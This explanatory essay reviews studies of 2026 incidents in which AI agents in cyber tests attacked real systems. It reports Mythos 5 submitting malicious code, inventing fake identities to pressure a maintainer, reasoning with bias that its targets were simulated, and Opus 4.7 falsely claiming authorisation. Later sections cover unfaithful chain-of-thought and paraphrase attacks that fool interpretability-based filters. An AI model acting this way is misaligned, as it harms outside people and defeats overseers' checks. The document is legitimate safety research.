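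In the worst attack in AISI's test, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public software project. A human maintainer stopped the attack by reading the code and rejecting it, without seeing the model's reasoning. The maintainer could judge the code without knowing whether that reasoning treated the project as real.

### When the written premise is not the reason

A reader with good information and plenty of time can still misjudge an action if the premise in the log isn't the one that led to it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint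 in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

A model could often answer these questions without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is harder to fake on tasks that a model cannot do without it. Hacking a network over many hours seems to be such a task, and the transcripts of the 2026 incidents are, as expected, fairly informative. But a model can need written reasoning to carry out a plan without needing it to decide whether the plan is acceptable.

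Anthropic changed its mind about its own transcripts. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, it said that it had been wrong to speak so confidently about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own statements. By then it had used four methods:

- It read the chain of thought alongside the actions.
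- It cut transcripts off at many points and asked the model questions about its situation.
- It edited what the model had seen and reran it from there, to find out whether its actions changed.
- It applied interpretability tools to the model's internal workings.

The findings differed from model to model. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. While working, it treated 72% of its tool results as part of the simulation and did not comment on whether another 27% were real or simulated. It clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three results, or about 1%. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems.

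The gap between 1% and 79% overstates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model was only commenting as it worked. The copies also hadn't seen the rest of the transcript, including the statement that there was no internet access. An agent with good reason to think it is in a simulation should read an ambiguous result as probably simulated, but this justification weakens as evidence accumulates. Suppose an agent is 99% sure it is in a simulation, then sees five independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the internet is real rises from 1% to about 71%. The signs wouldn't truly be independent, since a perfect replica would produce all five together, but that is a reason to run a test. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and never tested the question systematically.

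Its answers to questions also changed in a suspicious way. Shortly after it settled on the plan to upload the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when it published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it retracted the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time.

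Anthropic then added signs that the target was real, just before Mythos 5 committed itself to the upload. The share of its reasoning in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So its beliefs made some difference, but it seems to have treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue.

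The interpretability tools gave similar evidence. Of 234 actions for which Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 showed internal signs that the model represented it as real. Anthropic gave this evidence little weight because the tools can produce plausible but false descriptions, a problem with interpretability tools more generally.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, seems to have been more honestly mistaken. After its target machine shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) considering whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then broke into neighbouring machines, which it took to be other contestants' targets, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Stopping was partly luck, since it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. But it always stopped when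 the researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the company was real. When the instructions offered a way to end the task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun, soon after finding its target gone.

Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and it acknowledged in 89% of its answers that its target was real. But in 75% of its answers it wrongly said that it was authorised to access the system, usually reasoning that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that no one had.

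The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. It never called its environment simulated either, though it described nearly all the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly to finish their assigned tasks. It found no sign that they had goals beyond those tasks, tried to evade oversight or co-ordinated with other agents, and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, and it has given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the transcripts for a separate investigation.

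### Accurate information that did not stop the attack

AISI's July test provides a cleaner comparison because the institute deliberately turned on internet access. It ran seven models 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, the one the maintainer stopped, Mythos 5 also created fake identities to pressure the maintainer. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

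Some runs here also had false inputs, because the instructions mistakenly implied that the task could not be solved within the permitted limits. But Mythos 5 also broke the limits in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. In August, AISI could not say how far the model had believed its targets were fictional, so the institute's researchers set out to test whether that belief mattered.

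Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case without using the real internet. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software that runs the model periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading terms such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 resumed its task from the edited summary, while a simulator generated realistic responses to its actions. The researchers ran 25 samples at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within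 the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

Mythos 5 continued to prepare or carry out the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet with about four or more clarifications, it usually answered, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples. This is concerning, as Järviniemi and colleagues say, but the instruction also prevented 22 attacks that the clarifications alone had not. Anthropic found something similar when it reran Opus 4.7. The table shows the share of reruns in which each model acted against its target. For Opus 4.7, this includes reruns in which it only read pages or data.

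| Model | What the researchers added | Acted against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5, AISI replay | Nothing | 100% |
| Mythos 5, AISI replay | 16 clarifications about who and what was real | 100% |
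| Mythos 5, AISI replay | The same clarifications and an instruction not to attack | 12% |

For both models, information about permission made far more difference than information about reality. This counts against the idea that robust perception would have prevented the attacks. A perfect detector of real people would have given Mythos 5 the same information as the clarifications, which did not change its behavior.

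However, the replay began when the attack was well under way, and models seem to have trouble stopping once they have started. In Anthropic's reruns of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if a reminder about the limits of the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. The same effect may explain why one blunt sentence stopped the upload in that incident while 16 clarifications in a summary failed in AISI's. The replay is therefore weak evidence about whether accurate information at the outset would have kept Mythos 5 from attacking.

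Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 types of invalid justification in Mythos 5's answers when they asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not real, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Every invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A merely careless model would presumably have made some mistakes in the other direction, so they regard the pattern as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task.

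The problem appeared in more than one model. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates for four other models were between 0% and 1%. When Mythos 5 did not try, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

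Anthropic published its own analysis of the July test, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. It counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic considered the case about as serious as the PyPI incident, although the model strayed somewhat less from its task because it had tried permitted methods first.

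The two organisations agree that newer Claude models behave better in these tests but disagree on why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behave better because they realise they are being tested. In the broader evaluation, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

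All of these tests give the model false inputs. The maintainer in the replay was not real, and neither was the internet. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave it out of their main analysis of the replay because they couldn't tell how it would behave if it believed what it saw. A model that nobody can fool about its situation would be safer against attackers, but developers would find it harder to test what it does when it thinks the stakes are real.

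### Good aims, bad aims and false beliefs

Whether these incidents were alignment failures depends on the definition of alignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines it as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. On this definition, all of the incidents were alignment failures.

Intent alignment gives a different result because it depends only on what a system is trying to do. In an example from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Christiano allows that an aligned AI may misunderstand an instruction, or may know too little about the world to foresee an action's bad side effect. Under his definition, an aligned agent could be deceived into doing a great deal of harm.

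Conversely, an agent may understand its situation and still do the wrong thing. This can happen through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but competently pursues the wrong thing in new conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the far end, often ignoring the coin. It could evidently see well enough to play the game, but it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than collect the coin.

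Suppose an AI office assistant that pays invoices saw only genuine ones in training. It would have earned the same rewards whether its goal was to pay what the firm owes or to clear the inbox. In use, it receives an invoice that may be forged.

| | It wants to pay what the firm owes | It wants to clear the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| **It judges the invoice correctly** | It refuses to pay a forged invoice. | It knows the invoice is forged and pays it. |
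| **It judges the invoice wrongly** | It takes a forged invoice for a genuine one and pays it. | It takes a genuine invoice for a forged one and pays it. |

The firm loses money in two of the four cases, which look the same from the outside but need different remedies. If the assistant was deceived, the firm should give it a better way to check invoices. If it knew the truth, better checks won't help, and somebody has to change its goal. In the other case with a bad goal, the assistant does what the firm wants by accident, so a good outcome doesn't show that its goal is good.

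An investigator can tell whether an assistant was deceived by a forged invoice or knew about the forgery by making the forgery obvious and seeing whether the assistant still pays. Anthropic and AISI ran the same kind of test when they edited the evidence in their transcripts. On this test, the internal research model comes closest to a deceived agent with acceptable aims, since it stopped whenever its own reasoning stated that the company was real. Opus 4.7 knew what its target was but wrongly believed it had permission, and it mostly held back when that belief was corrected. Mythos 5 in AISI's replay looks more like the assistant that knows the invoice is forged. "Bad aims" here means any aim that differs from what the people in charge want, such as finishing the exercise regardless of who gets hurt, even if there is no malice.

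A defender of robustness could reply that goal misgeneralisation is itself a robustness failure, because the agent stops behaving correctly in unusual conditions. That is fair if robustness means correct behaviour on unusual inputs. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that something similar may have happened to Mythos 5, whose alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. But the argument about interpretability depends on false perceptions, so it gives no reason to think that correcting them would help an agent whose perceptions are already accurate.

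The table also separates an agent's beliefs from its aims, but the two may not be separate in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task go ahead, although they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect. If they are right, the model's false belief that its targets were simulated came partly from its aims, and better inputs alone would not have corrected it.

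## Whether interpretability tools work on models that are easily fooled

Interpretability tools that read the numbers a model computes, rather than its chain of thought, do not depend on that chain of thought being truthful. But they may still need robustness, because a very small change to a model's input can greatly change their explanation of the model.

Suppose the engineer has a tool that lists the features active in the car's vision system. For a clean stop sign, the list includes "stop sign". When somebody adds stickers, the list shows "speed limit" instead. If the car drives through the junction, the model is fragile and the tool has correctly shown how it failed. If the car still brakes, the model probably recognised the sign, and the stickers fooled only the tool. The model and the tool may also both be working, and the engineer may have mislabelled the "stop sign" feature, which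 really responds to any red octagon. Making the model more robust would fix only the first of these three faults.

### Unstable explanations of images

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. A saliency map scores each pixel by how strongly a tiny change to it would affect the classifier's confidence in its answer. For example, a doctor can use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) made changes to 512 images that were too small for people to notice and did not change the classifier's answers. Even when the changes were random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Deliberate changes had a larger effect, and in one picture, which the classifier labeled "trailer truck" both before and after, they moved the map's focus from the truck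 to a cloud above it.

Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the maps' instability to the network rather than to the maps. If S(x) is the classifier's score for its answer on image x, the map is the gradient ∇S(x), the slope of the score in each pixel's direction. A small change δ to the image changes the map by approximately H × δ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the score curves. A linear model's score has no curvature, so its map is the same for every image and an attacker cannot change it. A deep network's sensitivity to each pixel changes from one image to the next, and its maps correctly reflect this. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) concluded from such failures that new interpretation methods were not enough and "models must be improved", which is close to the case for robustness first.

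A stable explanation can be wrong. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree, a program that sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. If its first question is whether some number is above 3, inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, and a correct explanation of the two decisions has to differ. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes the general point that a faithful explanation of an over-sensitive model will also be unstable. But *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that an explanation much more sensitive than its model must be unfaithful at some nearby input. Instability therefore counts against a tool only to the extent that it exceeds the model's own instability.

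### Stand-ins for parts of a model

At each layer, a language model represents every token of text as a list of numbers called activations. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning by itself, because it responds to many unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to copy this list by way of a much longer one that is almost entirely zeros. If h is the model's list of activations, the autoencoder computes

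z = φ(W₁h + b₁), and then ĥ = W₂z + b₂,

where φ sets most entries of z to zero, and training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ until ĥ is close to h. Each entry of z is a feature. One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active at a time. To label a feature, researchers usually have another language model read passages that activate it and summarise what they have in common.

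A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but a different training target. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron, a block that transforms each token's activations separately. A transcoder is trained to predict the block's output from its input. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder approximates the state between steps.

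*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the features of a sparse autoencoder as learned approximations of a model, not components of it. An engineer who reads these features is relying on an approximation that may be accurate on ordinary text but inaccurate on text that somebody has altered.

### How far a paraphrase changes the features

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested stand-ins for models from five open-weight families, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. They took sentences from Wikipedia text and chose an ambiguous word in each. They then varied the text before that word at three strengths, by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word with a synonym, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. At each layer, they compared the 20 most active features for the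 original with those for the altered version, using the Jaccard index. For two sets A and B, this is the number of members they share divided by the number of different members they have altogether:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The Jaccard index, J, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. In one example, the sentence was a question about how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online. Four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" had biological labels, including one about mould. After an attack replaced one other word with a synonym, only three of the original eight features remained in the top eight, and none of the four biological ones did. The two lists contained 13 distinct features in total, so J = 3/13, or about 0.23. A filter that blocked requests based on the biological features would have let the altered request through.

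The table gives the overlap of the top 20 at each stand-in's worst layer.

| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
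| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features remained, and 0.05 means that about two did. GPT-2's autoencoder is by far the worst case. With Gemma 2's autoencoder, about 15 of the 20 features remained after one synonym substitution, even at the worst layer.

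GPT-2's transcoder was far more stable than its autoencoder on the same kinds of paraphrase. The comparison is inexact because the two read the model at slightly different points, but it suggests that much of the instability comes from the autoencoder rather than GPT-2. With Gemma 2, the autoencoder was more stable than the transcoder, so transcoders aren't more stable in general.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a real paraphrase. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that its paraphrases produced, drew a box around them with a lower and an upper limit for each number, and searched the box for the point with the least overlap. If two paraphrases give activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which neither produces. The worst point may therefore not correspond to any possible sentence. In the laboratory example, the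 biological features left the list at a point the search had found, so the synonym alone might not have removed them.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to the effects of ordinary rewording. It reports a test in which a language model replaced one word of a real input with a synonym, without trying to mislead the autoencoder. Across five autoencoders, 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same, equivalent to a Jaccard index of about 0.5 to 0.6. None of the individual features chosen for tracking switched on or off. So a harmless edit changes roughly a third of the most active features, which is a lot, but it doesn't usually remove the particular feature an auditor cares about.

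### What a proof can guarantee

An attack may not find the worst case, so Ladner and Althoff also looked for proofs, starting with whether the stand-in matches the model. They call a sparse autoencoder δ-equivalent to the model on a box if, for every h in the box, every number in its copy ĥ is within δ of the corresponding number in h. A transcoder's output is instead compared with the output of the block it replaces.

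The verifier proves such a bound by working with the whole box at once. Suppose a feature's score is 3x − 2y, where x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. The score must then lie between 1 and 6. At the steps where φ sets entries to zero, the exact set of possible results is too complicated to track, so the verifier replaces it with a simpler set that contains it. The resulting bound is always valid but may be much too high. The largest mismatch an attack can find gives a lower bound, and the smallest valid δ lies between the two.

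In an early layer of GPT-2, the autoencoder's certified gap was below 1, about the size of the change that the altered inputs caused in the model's own activations. The certified gap was much larger in later layers. Looser proofs can't fully explain the increase, because the mismatch that attacks found also grew.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with an extra penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This verification-aware training cut the certified gap by roughly 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but it also lost some accuracy on unaltered text. The guarantee is still weak. The median certified gap after retraining was about 50, although the typical box at that layer extended only about 0.7 from its centre in its widest direction. For a quarter of the test sentences, the certified gap was above 870.

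The guarantee for the features themselves is weaker still. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 only if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible score. In GPT-2's layer 6, only two or three of the original 20 passed this test, which guarantees a Jaccard index of 0.05 to 0.08. The other 17 or 18 may also stay, but nobody has proved that they do. Even in the retrained autoencoder, more than 5,500 features could be active somewhere in the average box, so there were many candidates to displace each of the 20.

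Ladner and Althoff suggest another reason, which is that GPT-2 itself is not very robust. Its next-token prediction changed on 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. Some of the instability is therefore real model behaviour that the autoencoder captured correctly, as the saliency maps did. It is hard to say how much, because a model can switch between two almost equally likely words with hardly any internal change, and it can also keep its prediction while reaching it in a different way. Separating the two causes would require comparing the features only on paraphrases that left the model's computation nearly unchanged, as measured without the autoencoder.

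High overlap would not be enough either. Ladner and Althoff imagine a stand-in that always shows the same harmless features. Its Jaccard index would be a perfect 1, but it would be as uninformative as the classifier that answers "speed limit" to every picture.

### Evidence that the tool is at fault

Li and colleagues altered a single token of each input to mislead the autoencoder, and only about 20% to 30% of the original top features remained. They could also switch off about 90% of the individual features they targeted. They then checked the model independently with linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on its activations to detect one broad concept, such as whether a request is harmful. The probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points on the altered inputs, and usually by less. The model still represented the concept, so the attack had fooled the autoencoder rather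 than the model.

The probes covered only four broad concepts, and some of the finer features may have changed because the altered token changed the meaning. But for a coarse question, such as whether a request is harmful, it is fairly clear that a more robust model would not have helped much, because the model had not been fooled. Li and colleagues think the results "should not be read as a verdict against SAEs" (sparse autoencoders) and hope researchers can learn to separate the reliable features from the rest.

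One cause of the unreliability is how some autoencoders choose which features to display. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and the top three scores are 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. A trivial rewording that changes the scores by only a hundredth or so can reverse the order of the last two, so that one feature replaces the other. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that after a paraphrase, the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

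Paraphrasing disrupts rare features most, which is a problem for safety work because features for dangerous subjects are likely to be rare. When Huang and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from about 65% to 50%, even though the autoencoder reproduced the model's activations more accurately. A developer who judged the autoencoder by that accuracy alone would have chosen the less reliable version. Training the autoencoder to preserve the order of features near the cutoff raised the survival rate of rare features by almost nine percentage points, without changing the model.

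Some of the remaining instability is regular enough to predict. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) varied the prompts given to eight language models and examined the models' activations with 27 sparse autoencoders. In all 27, adding irrelevant context or changing the format shifted the features more than small edits to wording or punctuation did. Features selected because they had moved in a consistent direction moved the same way on new prompt variants about 95% of the time. An auditor who knows about such a shift could allow for it.

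The model's own robustness may also help interpretability tools a little. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), autoencoders reconstructed an adversarially trained model's activations with 2.65% less error than a standard model's.

### Mistakes by the reader

A stable feature can still mislead if its label is too broad. People choose a label by looking at text that activates the feature, so they don't see text that should have activated it but didn't. Tian and colleagues tested for this by generating new passages similar to the ones that activated each feature. Most features responded reliably, but of 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of a sample of missed passages indistinguishable from the originals.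 An auditor might therefore wrongly conclude that a request is harmless because a feature labelled "harmful requests" is inactive.

Interpretability scores offer little protection against this. Usually one language model writes a label for a feature and another tests how well the label predicts the feature's activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) warns that high scores do not show that an autoencoder has found anything the model uses. As its title suggests, networks with random weights can get similar scores. According to van der Ben, Roch and colleagues in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the scores also depend on how researchers set up the test, so they aren't a stable property of the feature.

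Interpretability tools can also fall short because of how people use them. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), participants looked at the words a classifier had relied on to spot deceptive reviews. When the words alone made little sense, participants often invented explanations, many of them incorrect. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found that auditors in an alignment audit made less use of autoencoder features than the information in them allowed. Both problems would remain even if the model and the tool were perfectly robust.

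### Which uses need stability under attack

Certifying a model is the most demanding use of interpretability tools. An auditor who wants to certify from a model's internals that it will never help with some kind of attack has to rule out every input that might make it do so, including inputs chosen to mislead the tool. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretations used to evaluate a model should come with some guarantee of robustness. Existing guarantees fall far short of what certification requires. Ladner and Althoff's proofs cover one layer at a time, near particular sentences. They hope to link the layers into a proof about a whole model, but at GPT-2's layer 6 their boxes were about five times too small for that. Even a perfectly faithful stand-in might also lack a feature for the dangerous behaviour, and its list would then look reassuring only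 because that feature was missing.

Live monitoring also needs stability under attack, because anyone can send inputs to a deployed system, but only the monitored features have to be stable. A monitor that watches one feature can still work if the other 19 all change, so a low Jaccard index does not by itself show that the monitor will fail. It will fail if an attack switches off that one feature, which Li and colleagues managed for most of their targets. Linear probes may also be better suited to monitoring than sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that autoencoders did worse than probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and partly for this reason gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

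A monitor's operators can reduce the damage from its errors if they know which readings to distrust. Mei and Ma trained simple safety classifiers on autoencoder features and tried to predict which correct decisions would repeatedly flip when the prompt was reworded or reformatted. Using only the classifier's original margin of confidence, they ranked a decision that would flip as more at risk than one that would not about 86% of the time for one model and 90% for another. Adding the regular shifts in the features raised this to 94% and 96%. The prompt changes were not deliberate attacks, so the method may do worse against someone trying to avoid review.

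Interpretability tools need much less robustness when they are used only to generate hypotheses. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features, among other methods, to investigate Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour before releasing it. If a feature suggests that a model has recognised a test, an investigator can remove the clues from the prompt and see whether the model behaves differently. A misleading feature then wastes some time, provided that the follow-up does not rely on the same feature. Researchers can measure a tool's benefit directly in auditing games, where investigators try, with and without the tool, to find a hidden behaviour that was trained into a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success in these games carries over to behaviour that arises naturally, which is a serious doubt about the tools but has little to do with attackers.

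Studying a fixed set of inputs is also fairly safe, because errors on individual texts tend to average out. Suppose a feature is active in 65% of texts on some subject and 20% of others. Its presence in one text is weak evidence, but over 500 texts of each kind, it should appear in about 325 and 100, give or take about 10. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) used 500 pairs of contrasting texts to find features for each of five personality traits, then had a language model paraphrase all the texts. The chosen features still separated the two sides. The one for conscientiousness was active in 349 texts on one side and 20 on the other. Errors average out only if they are largely independent, and they won't be if an attacker wrote the texts. The logs of a break-in, for example, are a fixed set of inputs, but the intruder may have chosen many of them.

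## Whether robustness depends on interpretability and alignment in turn

If other alignment methods have to wait for robustness, researchers must be able to achieve robustness without them, and it isn't clear that they can. Some evidence suggests that a network cannot be robust unless its concepts match people's, which is arguably a form of alignment. Interpretability research has also helped expose and repair a weakness in a widely used vision model.

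### How much a network calls a cat

A network that recognises cats will also classify as cats many images that no person would. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how large this mismatch is in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images x for which p(c | x) > 0.9, where p(c | x) is the network's confidence that x belongs to c.

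Most of their networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. To sample the "cat" manifold, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a cat. With a standard network, the results still looked like noise.

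They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Samples that vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others score 3. The standard network's manifolds scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Another measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The results were similar for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP's manifold for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its manifold for "a photo of a bedroom".

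To explain why this makes a network easy to fool, Salvatore and colleagues used a toy model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and there are D − d such directions. The second term covers the other directions, in which the image may still lie beyond the ellipsoid's edge.

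With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as between two random images. With d = 3,060, the first term falls to 2. Salvatore and colleagues put the total squared distance at about 50 for an ellipsoid that extends in every dimension, using radii that roughly match the volume of the standard network's manifold. Nearly any image is then fairly close to the "cat" region and, by the same argument, to the region for every other class.

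The formula also shows that high dimension alone does not make a region close to other points. If R is close to zero, the two terms add up to about D/6 whatever d is, so a tiny region with 3,072 dimensions is about as far away as a single point. A squared distance of 50 is also still too far for the standard attack on CIFAR-10, which may change each number by at most 8/255 and so can cover a squared distance of only about 3. The toy model explains why a large, high-dimensional region is relatively close to everything, but not why such small attacks succeed.

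Salvatore and colleagues therefore tested the idea on 18 real networks that varied widely in robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under a set of strong attacks. More robust networks had manifolds with fewer dimensions, and random images were farther from those manifolds. For the least robust networks, the distance was close to zero. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, samples from three of the lowest-dimensional classes even looked like a horse, a dog and a deer. But the most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs.

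They conclude that nobody can solve adversarial examples without bringing the dimensions of machine concepts close to those of human ones. The evidence is a correlation across networks and a derivation in a toy model. But training against attacks might produce both robustness and lower dimensions, without the lower dimensions causing the robustness. Training networks directly for low dimension and checking whether they become robust would be a better test. The correlation between dimension and distance may also come partly from the sampling method. If a network classifies noise as a cat after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies equally in every direction, so a short distance automatically produces a high dimension. One network also reached a robust accuracy of 43% although its concepts had between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions, so a fair amount of robustness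 is possible with concepts very unlike ours.

### Bugs or features

Robustness may also require human-like concepts for a simpler reason. Zack M. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, points out that a large enough change will turn any image into any other. A robust classifier is therefore one whose answer changes only when a person's would. No program can check this by itself, because an altered image is an adversarial example only if people still see the original object in it. So robustness requires some match with human concepts partly by definition, and Salvatore and colleagues add an estimate of how bad the present match is.

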